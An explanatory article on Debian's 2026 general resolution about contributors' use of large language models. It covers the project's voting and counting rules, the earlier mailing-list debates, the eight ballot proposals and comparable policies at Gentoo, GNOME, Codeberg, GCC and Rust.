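# Debian's 2026 general resolution on LLM usage: the ballot options and how the vote was decided

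## How Debian makes decisions and counts votes

In August 2026 the members of Debian, a free operating system that volunteers build around the Linux kernel, voted on whether contributors may use large language models in their work for the project. The vote was a general resolution (GR), Debian's procedure for deciding a question by a vote of its whole membership. The ballot listed eight proposals and a default option, "None of the above" (NOTA), and voters ranked the options in order of preference. Debian (2026) counted 425 ballots. The winning proposal, "Responsible Use of Generative AI", neither endorses nor prohibits the tools, and it encourages contributors to disclose their use without requiring it.

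A large language model (LLM) is a program trained on a large amount of text, usually including source code, to produce new text or code on request. Developers use LLMs to search and review code, try out prototypes, make repetitive changes across many files or write finished code. The Debian developer Sean Whitton listed these uses in a message that Lucas Nussbaum answered in *Re: GR -- Allow AI-Assisted Contributions* (2026).

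### The project and its members

Ian Murdock started Debian in 1993 with an open invitation to programmers to assemble a complete system around Linux, which was then new. Debian says it now has around 1,000 developers, who also work on web administration, graphic design, documentation and the legal analysis of licences. Most of the software they distribute is written outside the project. According to an older edition of the Debian FAQ, the project's main contribution is to package existing programs and pass bug reports back to their authors.

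A package contains a program and its scripts, documentation and configuration information. Linuxtopia's *What is Debian GNU/Linux?* explains that each package has a maintainer, who keeps it up to date, tracks its bugs and stays in touch with the program's authors. Debian 13, released in August 2025, contains 69,830 packages (Debian, 2025).

Debian developers call the outside projects "upstream". If a group of programmers publishes a text editor, for example, their code is upstream code, even if they wrote it with an LLM. The Debian maintainer then writes instructions for building the editor on Debian, lists the other packages it needs and records its copyright and licence. That work is a direct contribution to Debian, including any build instructions the maintainer generates with an LLM. Work on Debian's web pages, documentation and own tools, such as lintian, which checks packages for mistakes,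 is also a direct contribution. Debian can set rules for its own contributors, but it has no authority over upstream programmers and could at most refuse to ship their software, so the strictest proposals of 2026 covered only direct contributions or conceded that a complete ban was impractical.

Anyone who helps Debian is a contributor, but only Debian developers, the full members, may vote, according to a table of roles on the Debian Wiki. Debian Maintainers may upload certain packages themselves but cannot vote. People who want to become developers with the right to upload any package should first maintain packages for at least six months, according to Debian's advice to newcomers. Those who mainly do other work can become non-uploading developers, who have the same vote. There were 1,045 developers at the time of Debian's *General Resolution* (2026) on LLM usage. Many of the people whose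 work its proposals would govern therefore could not vote, although they could join the discussion.

### How a proposal reaches the ballot

Most decisions in Debian never come to a vote. Under version 1.9 of the constitution, ratified in March 2022 (Debian 2022), an individual developer may make any decision about their own work. A Project Leader, whom the developers elect each year, appoints delegates for particular tasks, and a Technical Committee of up to eight developers rules on technical disputes. Through a GR, the developers can override the Leader or a delegate by a simple majority, and the committee by a 2:1 majority. A GR cannot make a volunteer do any particular work, but members must not actively work against a properly made decision.

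Any developer may propose a GR if enough other developers second it. (The constitution has "sponsor" for the same role.) The number depends on the size of the membership. If *n* is the number of developers, then

Q = √n / 2, and K = the smaller of Q and 5,

and a proposal needs K seconds. With 1,045 developers Q is about 16.2, so K is 5. It would fall below 5 only if Debian shrank to fewer than 100 developers. The Project Leader and the Technical Committee need no seconds at all. Nor does a second have to agree with the text: in 2026 Pierre-Elliott Bécue seconded a ban on LLM contributions and also wrote a rival proposal to accept them.

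The first proposal to get the required seconds creates a ballot with two options, itself and NOTA. Other developers can then add competing options on the same terms. A proposer may amend their own text unless one of its seconds objects within 24 hours. If a proposer withdraws, someone else may take over the option to keep it on the ballot. No editor reconciles the texts, so a ballot can include several proposals that differ by only a sentence or two.

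Discussion lasts at least two weeks and normally at most three. Within those limits, each new option or amendment resets the end of discussion to one week after the change. A change on day 10 moves the end to day 17, but one on day 18 moves it only to day 21, the three-week limit. The Project Leader may lengthen or shorten the minimum and the maximum by up to a week each. The Project Secretary, who conducts the vote, must publish the ballot within seven days of the end of discussion. Voting then lasts two weeks, which the Leader may also lengthen or shorten by up to a week.

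This timetable dates from January 2022, when developers approved Russ Allbery's proposal in Debian's *General Resolution* (2021) on the resolution process. Until then the timing of a vote was discretionary, and Allbery objected that someone could call one early to cut off discussion while others were still drafting alternatives. Wouter Verhelst accepted much of that reasoning but opposed a fixed limit. He argued that controversial questions are the most likely to need extra time, and that a result is open to challenge if a relevant option never reached the ballot. He proposed extensions that would become harder to obtain as the weeks passed. Developers overwhelmingly preferred both proposals to the default, and they preferred Allbery's to Verhelst's by 107 votes to 82.

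The same reform replaced the default option, "Further discussion", with "None of the above". Allbery thought the old name discouraged people from ranking the default above proposals they wanted to reject, because doing so looked like a request for more debate.

### Why the ballots are secret

Until 2022 Debian kept votes secret in Project Leader elections but published each developer's name and ranking after a general resolution. That practice drew criticism in 2021, when the project voted on a statement about Richard Stallman's return to the board of the Free Software Foundation, which he had founded. *Secret ballot and RMS Resolution* (2021), a message to a Debian mailing list, pointed to personal attacks during the debate and warned that voters might not feel able to express their views.

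Several developers said they were uncomfortable voting under their own names. Sam Hartman cited them in Debian's *General Resolution* (2022) on voting secrecy. He proposed hiding voters' identities, dropping the requirement to vote by email and creating a way to override the secretary. Judit Foglszinger offered a narrower proposal that hid identities, guaranteed that voters could verify the count and left the other rules unchanged. Holger Levsen argued for keeping votes public. He thought no system could be fully both secret and transparent, and that a system only a few people could inspect would be undemocratic.

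Foglszinger's version won narrowly. As a constitutional amendment, it needed three voters who preferred it to "none of the above" (NOTA) for every one who preferred NOTA. The count was 185 to 61, and one more voter preferring NOTA would have defeated it. The vote was public, since the form in *Draft ballot voting secrecy GR* (2022) carried a notice that the project would publish "who voted what".

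Debian still publishes the list of people who voted and, separately, every ranking without a name, so anyone can repeat the count. Voters can find and check their own ballots using a cryptographic hash attached to each one, a string of characters that the voter can recompute from a secret sent to them in an encrypted email. These checks answer part of Levsen's objection, but nobody outside the secretary's system can match the whole list of names to the rankings.

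Ballot secrecy mattered to at least some voters in 2026. In *Debian’s General Resolution on AI and LLM*, Hertzog (2026) was glad that colleagues could vote according to their beliefs without fear. He had friends in every camp and had hesitated twice before publishing his own reasoning because he feared alienating them.

### Three routes to a policy, two thresholds

The Social Contract is Debian's founding statement of commitments. In the current version, ratified in October 2022 (Debian, 2022), the project promises, among other things, to remain entirely free software, to keep its bug reports public and to put its users and free software first. The accompanying Debian Free Software Guidelines (DFSG) are a ten-point test for licences, which must let anyone obtain a program's source code, modify it and pass it on. The constitution classes both texts as Foundation Documents, and changing either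 takes a 3:1 majority over NOTA. If 400 voters express a preference between such a change and NOTA, at least 300 must favour the change.

The Code of Conduct is easier to alter. It governs behaviour on mailing lists, chat channels and Debian's other forums, and administrators can ban people who seriously or persistently break it. When developers adopted it through Debian's *General Resolution* (2014), they needed only a simple majority. They also voted, 141 to 128, to require a GR for later changes instead of leaving them to the Project Leader, and Debian (2014) included that rule in the code's closing lines. A proposal to add rules about LLMs to the code therefore needs only more voters to rank it above NOTA than below it.

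A position statement has the same threshold, as does a later GR to replace it. Section 4.1(5) of the constitution lets developers issue nontechnical policy documents, including statements "about issues of the day".

The majority a proposal needs depends on which document it would change, not on how strict it is. Two of the 2026 proposals would have barred AI output from direct contributions, but only the one that amended the Social Contract needed a 3:1 majority.

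### The count, step by step

Voters in 2026 ranked the options from 1 to 9 on a ballot, which they signed cryptographically and emailed. They could give several options the same rank or leave some blank. Blank options counted as tied with each other, below every ranked option. *Debian General Resolution 2026/002 — "LLM usage in Debian": ballot option comparison* (2026) was a page where voters could drag the options into order to generate the text of a ballot. It had LLM-generated summaries of the proposals and a warning at the top asking voters to read the full texts.

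Section A.5 of Debian's constitution contains the counting rule. Below, V(A,B) is the number of voters who prefer option A to option B, and D is the default option, NOTA.

1. **Quorum.** The secretary drops any proposal A for which V(A,D) is less than 3Q, or three times half the square root of the number of developers. With 1,045 developers that is 48.49, so a proposal needs 49 people who rank it above NOTA. Overall turnout plays no part.
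2. **Majority.** A proposal stays in only if V(A,D) is larger than V(D,A) and at least N times as large. N is 3 for a change to a Foundation Document and 1 for an ordinary proposal.
3. **Pairwise defeats.** The secretary compares the remaining options two at a time. A defeats B if V(A,B) is greater than V(B,A).
4. **Schwartz set.** If A defeats B and B defeats C, then A defeats C "transitively", through a chain. An option belongs to the Schwartz set unless some other option defeats it, directly or through a chain, and it has no chain leading back.
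5. **Weakest defeat.** If options inside the Schwartz set defeat one another, the secretary strikes out the weakest of those defeats and works out the chains and the set again, as often as necessary. The weakest defeat is the one with the fewest votes on the winning side. Where two are level on that count, the weaker is the one with more votes on the losing side.
6. **Casting vote.** Once no defeats remain inside the set, its sole member wins. If it has several members, the Project Leader chooses among them.

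Usually, one option beats every other option in their pairwise contests. This option, called the Condorcet winner, is the only member of the Schwartz set because no other option defeats it, directly or through a chain of defeats. The later steps are then unnecessary. NOTA stays in the comparisons, but every proposal that survives the quorum and majority checks has already beaten it, so NOTA wins only when those checks eliminate every proposal.

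Debian checks each option against the default, NOTA, before comparing the options with each other, so a proposal that needs 3:1 and falls short drops out even if it would have beaten all its rivals. When options beat each other in a circle, dropping one of them for lack of quorum can change the winner even though that option had no chance itself, and voters can hardly foresee this. *Quorum in the Debian Voting System* gives an example with 53 ballots and a quorum of 45, in which one option has only 44 votes over the default and drops out, leaving three others that beat each other in a circle.

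### Nine voters and a cycle

Circles of this kind can arise even when every voter's ranking is consistent. Suppose all nine members of an organisation vote on X, Y and Z. Four rank them X, Y, Z, three rank them Y, Z, X, and two rank them Z, X, Y. Everyone puts NOTA last. Quorum is three times half the square root of nine, or 4.5. All nine voters prefer each proposal to NOTA, so all three go forward under an ordinary majority requirement.

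| Contest | Votes for the winner | Votes for the loser |
|---|---|---|
| X beats Y | 6 (the groups of four and two) | 3 |
| Y beats Z | 7 (the groups of four and three) | 2 |
| Z beats X | 5 (the groups of three and two) | 4 |

There is no Condorcet winner, because X defeats Y, Y defeats Z and Z defeats X. Each option defeats the others either directly or through a chain of defeats, so all three are in the Schwartz set. The secretary therefore looks for the defeat with the fewest votes on the winning side, which is Z's defeat of X, with 5 votes. The other two defeats have 6 and 7.

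After that defeat is dropped, X still beats Y and Y still beats Z, so X beats Z indirectly. No option now beats X, directly or indirectly, so the Schwartz set shrinks to X alone and X wins.

Five of the nine voters preferred Z to X, the winner, and have reason to complain. But six preferred X to Y and seven preferred Y to Z, so any winner would have left a majority preferring another option. Debian's rule sets aside the majority with the fewest voters, which here is the five who preferred Z to X. Comparing the leads instead would give the same result here because all nine voters ranked every option. The two measures can give different results when voters rank options equally. A win by 8 to 2 has a bigger lead than a win by 10 to 9, but Debian's rule treats it as the weaker defeat because fewer voters are on the winning side.

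### Why similar proposals do not split the vote

If each voter could choose only one proposal, a view with several versions on the ballot could lose because its supporters split their votes. If five of nine voters want to allow AI tools and four want a ban, the permissive proposal wins 5–4 in a straight choice. But if the ballot also includes a second permissive proposal that differs by one sentence, and the five split three to two between the two versions, the ban wins with four votes even though a majority prefers either permissive proposal.

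On a ranked ballot, the five voters who favor a permissive text can rank both texts above the ban, in either order. Each text still beats the ban 5–4, because a contest between two options depends only on which one each voter ranks higher. A third option takes no votes from either. The count also compares the two permissive texts with each other. If the ban's four supporters rank them equally, the more popular text wins 3–2. If those four prefer one, they can decide which permissive text wins.

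Debian calls its voting method Cloneproof Schwartz Sequential Dropping. "Clones" are options that every voter ranks next to each other, and real proposals seldom meet that definition exactly. A new option can still change the result if it beats the previous winner or creates a cycle. A long ballot also takes more work to read and rank. When arguing for longer discussions, Verhelst said that Debian's method "does not suffer directly from too many options", but acknowledged that voters get tired.

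The 2022 secrecy vote supports his view that a missing option can do more harm than an extra one. Hartman's broad proposal failed its 3:1 requirement and also lost to public voting, 114 to 137. Foglszinger's narrower version beat public voting, 142 to 107. If Hartman's had been the only secrecy proposal on the ballot, the same preferences would have kept Debian's votes public.

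## How the question reached the ballot

Debian developers had argued about AI-generated contributions for more than two years before they voted. Discussions in 2024 and 2025 ended without a decision, and a draft resolution in February 2026 did not advance beyond discussion on the mailing list. The formal procedure began only in July 2026, with a proposal to ban LLM contributions.

### Two earlier discussions

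On 2 May 2024, Tiago Bortoletto Vaz asked the project to "discuss and decide" how it would treat AI-generated content. He pointed to Gentoo, another Linux distribution, which had recently banned such contributions over copyright, quality and ethics. Vaz agreed with Gentoo's reasons but thought many questions were still unanswered, and he wanted to know how his colleagues felt before anyone drafted a proposal.

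A participant who signs as Ansgar replied that AI was "just another tool", like Photoshop, Gmail or Windows, which people also used to make contributions. Russ Allbery was dubious about Gentoo's ban because Gentoo admitted it could not enforce it. Vaz then said AI-assisted code worried him less, "at least for now", than LLMs "mindlessly applied" to bug reports, chat, the wiki and the admission of new members. In reply, Stefano Zacchiroli suggested looking at scientific journals, which let authors use AI to improve what they have written.

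According to *Detailed Summary of the Debian AI-Generated Content Discussion (May 2024)*, Vaz concluded that Debian was far from consensus and that each team should apply its own criteria for the time being. An LLM wrote this summary, and Nussbaum posted it in 2026 with a warning that he had not checked it. The outcome is not in doubt, since Debian still had no policy when the argument resumed. The summary also describes a copyright dispute in which Dominik George argued that AI output derives from copyrighted works, making it impossible to write the accurate copyright file that Debian requires. Allbery preferred to wait for an actual problem. He thought that if AI content in a particular program turned out to violate the DFSG, Debian should handle it like any other bug.

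The 2025 discussion was about AI models that Debian might distribute. A model can carry a free licence even if its makers withhold the training data or the training program. Mo Zhou wanted Debian to declare that such a model does not comply with the DFSG. Debian opened the discussion on 21 April 2025, and at least eight developers seconded Zhou's proposal, but Zhou withdrew it. Nussbaum later called the 2025 discussion "an entirely different topic" from his own draft, which dealt with contributions made with AI tools.

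Under Thorsten Glaser's counter-proposal of May 2025, anything generated with a model could be at most as free as the model itself. A program written with a non-free model could therefore not enter "main", the part of Debian's archive reserved for free software. Glaser resubmitted the text on 26 February 2026, adding that he had little time to work on it. Ansgar objected that it would exclude the Linux kernel, the Python interpreter, the LLVM compiler project and all the software that depends on them. Glaser's text did not reach the August ballot. He seconded option 1, the Social Contract ban, which avoids Ansgar's objection because it does not restrict upstream code.

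### The draft of February 2026

Lucas Nussbaum sent his draft to Debian's voting list on 18 February. In *GR -- Allow AI-Assisted Contributions* (2026), he wrote only that "recent discussions" had probably made a general resolution necessary. LWN.net, a news site about Linux and free software, reported in its *Weekly Edition for March 12, 2026* (2026) that it was unclear which discussions he meant.

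Nussbaum later wrote that many developers had tried AI tools, found them helpful and were probably already using them for Debian, but kept quiet because some colleagues attacked anyone who admitted it. Soren Stoutner described frequent emails saying that someone should withdraw their contributions because they had used AI. One thread that month had the subject line "DFSG-new-queue is AI-generated". On 3 March, in a message quoted by Simon Richter (2026), Nussbaum explained that he had concentrated on direct contributions "because that's what was attacked".

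His draft allowed AI-assisted contributions, including work generated entirely by an LLM, on seven conditions. Contributors would have to check the terms of the tool and the licences of any existing material in its output, take full responsibility for the result and disclose substantial unedited output. They would also have to label AI-generated text in discussions, consult colleagues before submitting bulk changes and keep confidential information out of AI tools.

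Nussbaum said he had based parts of the text heavily on guidance from the Linux Foundation, the Fedora distribution's policy and the restrictions adopted by Matplotlib, a Python charting library. He had also used AI tools to improve his draft, and one had suggested the confidentiality condition.

He did not expect to change anyone's mind about AI. He compared the subject to politics and to the old argument over the best text editor, and proposed that developers agree to disagree about AI in general and decide how to work together in Debian. He also noted that other organisations, including Apache, Eclipse and LLVM, already had policies or guidelines.

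### Calls to wait and calls to vote

Harlan Lieberman-Berg asked Nussbaum not to go ahead. Lieberman-Berg wrote that a GR was for "when a decision is ready to be made", and that holding one while the wider free software community was still debating would be premature and "extremely divisive -- even schismatic". Holger Levsen agreed emphatically. Vaz also agreed, welcoming a discussion but not yet a vote.

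Pierre-Elliott Bécue was "a bit unsettled" by the speed. He thought that people who were not Debian members would have too little time to give their opinion, which was serious because they could not vote. Nussbaum replied that he had only circulated a draft, and that three or four weeks of discussion would follow even after a formal start. He asked whether Debian really needed longer than that to prepare a suitable ballot.

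Those who wanted a vote disagreed about what it should decide. Stoutner thought the pressure on individual contributors meant Debian could no longer go without an official policy. Jonathan Dowland, more cautiously, wanted a vote because he thought it might be safer to forbid some AI-generated content now and relax the rule later than to try the reverse. He added that a GR need not end the discussion, because later decisions could refine or overturn its result.

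Aigars Mahinovs thought Nussbaum's proposal was very good. He suggested adding instruction files that would tell AI agents, for example, to change as few lines as possible and to avoid new dependencies. Matthew Vernon thought the draft played down the ethical objections. He described scrapers that ignored website owners' restrictions and overloaded their servers, the environmental cost of new data centres, and bogus security reports sent to free software projects. He wanted Debian to take a clear stand against generative AI and urge other projects to do the same.

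Marc Haber, who later wrote the winning proposal, option 5, took a small part in the thread. He agreed with another participant that Debian should be open to the technology, judge contributions by their quality and hold contributors responsible for them. He was also interested in having the LLM's original output recorded in Git, the version-control system, so that others could tell how much of the final work was human. He said copyright remained a problem. In option 5 he kept the emphasis on quality and responsibility, left the copyright question open and did not ask anyone to record the original output.

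Debian's thread index (2026) lists 67 messages from 29 people over about ten days. Four of them (Nussbaum, Bécue, Haber and Levsen) later wrote options for the August ballot. Bécue and Levsen had objected to the timing in February.

### What a rule should cover

Allbery asked anyone drafting a proposal to describe precisely which technologies it would affect. Nussbaum thought the specific technology mattered little, and as an experiment he wrote a version of his draft that didn't name any. He compared the problem to the Linux kernel developers' former use of BitKeeper, a proprietary version-control system. He asked whether Debian, if it rejected tools because of their computing costs or proprietary parts, would also reject automated testing, non-free text editors and spellcheckers.

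Sean Whitton was not persuaded. In a passage that Mahinovs quoted, he agreed that it was time to find a way to disagree about LLMs, but said the sceptics objected to how LLMs in particular are made and what happens when people use them. He also wanted voters to be able to distinguish between uses, for example by accepting LLMs for refactoring, which reorganises existing code without changing what it does, but rejecting newly generated code. He thought people should be able to vote for such a rule even if Debian could not detect violations.

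Nussbaum doubted that this would work in practice, because all the problems of AI-assisted coding arise as soon as a tool adds lines to a program. Option 7, "Debian is created by humans", was a later, related proposal that would have barred AI output but allowed contributors to use AI for research and analysis. Code refactored by AI would probably have counted as output. Whitton seconded the option.

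Nussbaum suggested another distinction, based on how free the tools are. Claude Code is a proprietary agent that sends requests to a commercial service running a closed model. A developer could instead combine an open-source agent with an open-weight model, such as Mistral's Vibe with Devstral 2. He was not sure the distinction would help, and noted that none of the policies he had listed made it. None of the eight proposals made permission to contribute depend on it either.

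Richter raised a practical problem with any permissive rule. Someone using AI needs enough skill to do the task unassisted and must also evaluate the result repeatedly. He accepted that some developers could do that, but said Debian could not assume it of everyone who wanted to contribute. Debian would have to vet people more strictly before letting them upload packages, which would make it harder to join, or have other developers approve each contribution, which would use up time that the tools were supposed to save.

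By 12 March the debate had mostly subsided, and Nussbaum had not formally submitted his draft. In an article titled "Debian decides not to decide on AI-generated contributions", LWN reported that the project had shelved the resolution "for now".

### From one proposal to eight

On 22 July 2026, Matthias Geiger, with Jesse Rhodes, submitted "Ban LLM contributions from Debian", as reported in Linuxiac's *Debian Developers Debate Ban on AI-Assisted Contributions* (2026). Geiger had not posted in the February thread. He listed sources including the Gentoo policy that Vaz had cited in 2024, a GNOME discussion, and the policy of the code-hosting service Codeberg.

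Debian dates the formal discussion from 23 July. By about 27 July there were four proposals, which Open Source For You's *Debian Eyes Project-Wide Rules For LLM Contributions* (2026) described as ranging from complete prohibition to regulated acceptance. These were probably options 1 to 4, since Debian seems to have lettered and numbered the proposals in order of arrival. The other four arrived before discussion closed. Gard Spreemann credits Geiger's proposal for some of the wording of option 7, and Levsen's option 8 repeats passages from Tobias Frost's option 6 almost word for word.

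| Option | Proposer | Seconds | Recorded changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, Social Contract ban | Matthias Geiger | 8 | None |
| 2, allow with conditions | Lucas Nussbaum | 9 | Two amendments |
| 3, reject as far as practical | Ian Jackson | 9 | One amendment |
| 4, accept for Debian work | Pierre-Elliott Bécue | 7 | One minor change |
| 5, responsible use | Marc Haber | 11 | None |
| 6, cautious approach | Tobias Frost | 6 | None |
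| 7, created by humans | Gard Spreemann | 9 | None |
| 8, climate statement | Holger Levsen | 17 | Corrections |

Debian extended the discussion from the two-week minimum to three weeks, the normal maximum, ending on 13 August. Nussbaum had predicted in February that three or four weeks would be enough, although by July many participants had already gone over their arguments.

Voting opened on 15 August, as Linuxiac's *Debian Opens Vote on the Future of AI-Assisted Contributions* reported, and ran until the end of 28 August. The Project Secretary issued a corrected ballot on the first day of voting, according to the comparison *Debian General Resolution 2026/002*. Its plain-text version, *Debian General Resolution* (2026), follows the corrected ballot for the numbering and text of the options. It titles option 1 "Ban LLM contributions from Debian via Social Contract", while the proposal's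 heading on Debian's vote page begins "No LLM contributions to Debian".

### How Nussbaum's text changed

Option 2 closely follows the February draft, but has six conditions instead of seven and a broader disclosure clause. In February, Nussbaum asked contributors to disclose a tool when they took a significant portion of a contribution from it "without manual modification". A maintainer who generated a 200-line script and then rewrote a few lines throughout could have argued that the script had been modified and needed no disclosure. Option 2 covers work that a tool has "generated or substantially assisted", so contributors are still expected to disclose the tool if they edit its output.

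The February draft also had a separate condition asking contributors to label AI-generated content in mailing-list and bug discussions. Nussbaum merged this into the general clause, which covers code, messages and bug discussions and asks contributors to make the disclosure clearly visible to the intended audience. The clause in option 2 is narrower in one respect, because it applies only when a significant portion of a contribution comes from a tool or relies substantially on one. The February condition on discussions included no minimum amount of AI-generated content.

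Both versions gave contributors some choice in how to disclose, such as adding an "Assisted-By:" line to a Git commit message. Both said that contributors "should" disclose, not that they must.

Nussbaum relaxed two other conditions. In February he had asked contributors to credit the owners of any existing copyrighted material in the output and to supply its licence terms. In Option 2 he instead asked them to verify that they have the right to submit the material under the relevant open-source licence. The February draft barred contributors from using any generative AI tool with confidential project information. Option 2 bars only tools that send data to "untrusted providers", so a developer could examine an embargoed security report with a model running on their own computer.

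Some of the February wording also appears in Haber's option 5, the proposal that beat Nussbaum's. Option 5 opens with the same explanation that the statement describes Debian's current position, which may evolve without another GR. Its section on bulk changes repeats the requirement that any automated process have a human overseer who "remains accountable for its behavior and output".

### Who seconded what

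All eight proposals had more than the five seconders they needed. Forty-nine developers seconded proposals a total of 76 times, and 19 of them seconded more than one. All eight proposers except Haber and Spreemann seconded at least one rival proposal. For example, Bécue seconded option 1, and Nussbaum seconded options 5 and 6.

Several developers helped put opposing policies on the ballot by seconding more than one proposal. Johannes Schauer Marin Rodrigues seconded the Social Contract ban, Bécue's proposal to accept AI work and Spreemann's ban on AI output. Vaz, who in February had wanted to wait, seconded options 3, 4 and 7. Andreas Tille seconded both Nussbaum's proposal and Levsen's climate statement.

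Nobody who seconded option 2 or option 5 also seconded option 1, 3 or 7, the three most restrictive proposals. But four of the seven people who seconded option 4, Bécue's proposal, also seconded at least one of those three. They may have seen his text as an acceptable fallback, or they may have wanted voters to have the choice.

The number of seconds was a poor guide to support in the vote. Levsen's climate statement had 17 seconds and Frost's cautious approach had six, but 276 voters ranked Frost's proposal above NOTA, compared with 225 for Levsen's.

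## The two proposals to ban AI output

Matthias Geiger's option 1 and Gard Spreemann's option 7 would have kept AI-written code out of Debian's own work. Option 1 would have excluded anything an LLM had helped to write, while option 7 would have excluded only what an LLM had written and let developers consult an LLM while they worked.

### What each ban covered

Option 1 would have added a sixth point to the Social Contract, headed "Works Created through the use of Large Language Models (LLMs)". The point would have ruled out "direct contributions to Debian written with the use or assistance of" LLMs and similar tools. Its list of such contributions included packaging, Debian's own software such as lintian, documentation and translations by Debian contributors, and official web resources, and ended with "etc." Geiger's preamble also included official communication from the project.

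Geiger's proposed ban did not cover upstream projects that use LLMs, software related to AI, or upstream patches and security fixes. Under the new point, upstream projects written with LLM help "may be included at a later date". Geiger presumably meant that Debian could widen the ban, but he did not explain how it would decide.

Geiger thought LLM contributions already conflicted with documents Debian had ratified, and he proposed the addition "to remove all doubt". Because of the document he chose to amend, the ban needed a 3:1 majority, and it fell far short. *Programming and GR 2026 002*, a Debian developer's review of the whole ballot, says the Social Contract was probably the best place for a ban, if Debian wanted one, but notes that a ban there would be hard to reverse.

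Spreemann's one-sentence rule disallows "the output of generative AI as direct contributions to Debian". His list of direct contributions is longer than Geiger's and includes messages, bug reports and patches sent to Debian's bug tracker, mailing lists or code-hosting site, Salsa.

Contributors could still have used AI to explore, research, analyse or critique. Spreemann reasoned that Debian has strict rules about what goes into the distribution but does not usually tell people which tools to use. He also thought that a developer who asks a model about a bug bears the risk of a wrong answer, but submitting that answer as a contribution passes the risk to other people.

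He did not say how much a developer must change AI output before it stops being AI output. *Programming and GR 2026 002* read the rule as allowing someone to have an LLM solve a problem and then write the same solution again independently. Renaming a few variables would presumably not be enough, but much ordinary editing falls between those cases.

### Four test contributions

Four invented examples help to compare the proposals:

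- **(a) The explained build failure.** A package no longer builds. The developer gives the error log to a model, which explains the cause, and the developer then writes the fix.
- **(b) The undisclosed patch.** A model writes a patch. The developer reviews it, tests it and uploads it without mentioning the model.
- **(c) The drafted bug report.** A developer finds a bug and takes notes, and a model turns the notes into a report for Debian's bug tracker.
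- **(d) The mass filing.** An AI agent examines Debian's archive and files bugs against 300 packages.

| Contribution | Option 1 | Option 7 |
|---|---|---|
| (a) Explained build failure | Probably forbids it | Allows it |
| (b) Undisclosed patch | Forbids it | Forbids it |
| (c) Drafted bug report | Unclear | Forbids it |
| (d) Mass filing | Unclear, but forbids any attached patches | Forbids it |

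In case (a), the result under option 1 depends on what counts as assistance. The developer typed every line of the fix but used the model's explanation to find the cause. Option 7 allows the fix because the model only analysed the problem. If the explanation had included a corrected line of code and the developer had pasted it into the package, option 7 would exclude the fix because it would contain AI output.

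Both bans exclude the patch in case (b), however carefully the developer tested it. They apply whether or not the developer discloses using AI, but a violation is much harder to notice without disclosure.

Geiger's list does not mention bug reports. He called the list non-exhaustive, but the only messages on it are official communications, and the AI-generated comparison *Debian General Resolution* interpreted option 1 as covering no other messages. The report in case (c) may therefore have been acceptable under Geiger's ban, although it sounds stricter than Spreemann's. Spreemann named bug reports, so under his rule the developer would have had to write the report without a model, but could have asked one to criticise the draft.

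The same gap in option 1 affects the 300 reports in case (d), but any packaging patches the agent attached would be direct contributions. Option 7 would have excluded the reports because the agent wrote them, but it would have let a developer use an agent to search the archive and then write up the findings by hand. Neither ban has a rule about bulk changes, but Debian already has a procedure for discussing mass bug filings in advance, which Lucas Nussbaum cited in option 2.

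### Where the two bans came from

Geiger credited three outside sources for some of his ideas and wording. Of these, Gentoo's policy is the closest to his own. Górny (2024) reported in *AI policy approved* that the Gentoo Council voted unanimously on 14 April 2024 to forbid content "created with the assistance of" AI tools that process natural language. Geiger used the council's objections on copyright, ethics and quality and added a fourth, the effect on Debian's community.

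Gentoo's council also said it could revisit the ban if someone made a case for a tool without those problems. Geiger included no such clause and put his rule in one of the documents hardest for Debian to change. Gentoo's ban was almost two years old when Arian Ott cited it as a current example in Debian's February 2026 discussion.

Loupe, the GNOME desktop project's image viewer, has a narrower policy, which its maintainer announced in March 2025 in *Loupe no longer allows generative AI contributions*. The policy bans generated code, documentation, issue reports and artwork, but contributors may use AI to answer questions, find information, and translate issues and comments into English. It is therefore closer to option 7 than to option 1, although it was Geiger who cited it.

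GNOME's projects make their own rules, and Loupe's text has spread among them. The GNOME forum question *Does GNOME has an official stance on LLM usage?* mentioned that libadwaita, a library for building GNOME applications, had adopted it. By June 2026 many GNOME projects had done so, according to Michael Catanzaro's *Please Do Not Ban AI-Assisted Issue Reports* (2026).

Members of the German association that runs Codeberg, the third source, voted 358 to 144 in July 2026 to prohibit "vibe-coded" projects, which consist mostly of AI-generated code. Codeberg's *Protecting our FLOSS commons from LLMs* said that moderators would not search for violations and that a project whose maintainers had accepted some LLM contributions was unlikely to get into trouble. In *Codeberg Divides*, the programmer Armin Ronacher objected to the change but thought a stricter rule would probably have been better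 than a vague one. He could no longer say what percentage of his recent projects he had written himself.

Spreemann drew on two policies that other projects announced while Debian's developers were still discussing the ballot. The steering committee of GCC, a compiler collection, announced its policy on 29 July 2026. Under its *AI Policy*, GCC declines "legally significant" contributions that contain or derive from LLM output. *What the GCC AI policy actually says, and the debate around it* (2026) put that threshold at roughly 15 lines. Linuxiac's *GCC Adopts Policy Rejecting Significant AI-Generated Code* reported that the rule also covers generated code that a person has rewritten.

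GCC's maintainers may accept smaller LLM contributions, and test cases of any size, if the contributor labels them. The policy does not restrict using AI for research, debugging or patch review as long as the output stays out of the contribution. GCC has committed to reviewing the policy by the start of 2027.

The other model was the Rust Project's *LLM Usage Policy*, which five teams adopted only for the main repository of the Rust programming language. The policy summarises its approach as allowing LLMs for answering questions, analysis and review, but "not to create". Other parts of Rust may make their own rules.

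Despite its summary, Rust's policy allows some LLM-written code as an experiment. The author must disclose the LLM's role, test the change thoroughly and find a reviewer who agrees in advance to look at it. The change must be unlikely to undermine the language's safety guarantees, though established members may depart from this condition. If LLMs created more than half of the changes merged in a six-week window, the teams must stop merging LLM-created changes until the share falls below half.

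Spreemann kept the distinction between analysing and creating but left out the exceptions. Option 7 does not exempt small fixes, test cases, labelled experiments or translation, although Loupe, GCC and Rust all permit translation in some form. A contributor who used an LLM to translate a bug report from Japanese into English would have broken option 7, even if every observation in the report was their own.

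### Copyright

Debian records the copyright and licence of the software it distributes. Geiger argued that nobody could do this reliably for LLM output, because it was uncertain whether courts would treat the output as copyrightable and whether the licences of the training data applied to it. Debian does not accept human work with an unclear legal status, and Geiger saw no reason to make an exception for LLMs.

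The developers had argued about this before. *debian project 202504 summary* records Ansgar's reply that people also produce derivative works when something inspires them. Dominik George answered that one can ask a person what they had been looking at, but an LLM has probably absorbed "everything" and there is no way to trace particular influences.

In February 2026 Thorsten Glaser distinguished training a model to discover trends from using a model to produce output. He said copyright law's exception for text and data mining covers such training unless the owner of the material has opted out in machine-readable form, and he doubted that AI companies respected the opt-outs. Ott thought that in the European Union Debian could not simply name the contributor as the copyright holder of AI-generated work.

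A ban on direct contributions would have removed only part of the uncertainty, because Debian would still have distributed upstream code written with LLMs, and there is far more upstream code than packaging. Russ Allbery had similarly said in 2024 that the problem went well beyond Debian's own contributions. Geiger's supporters could answer that Debian should at least not add to the problem.

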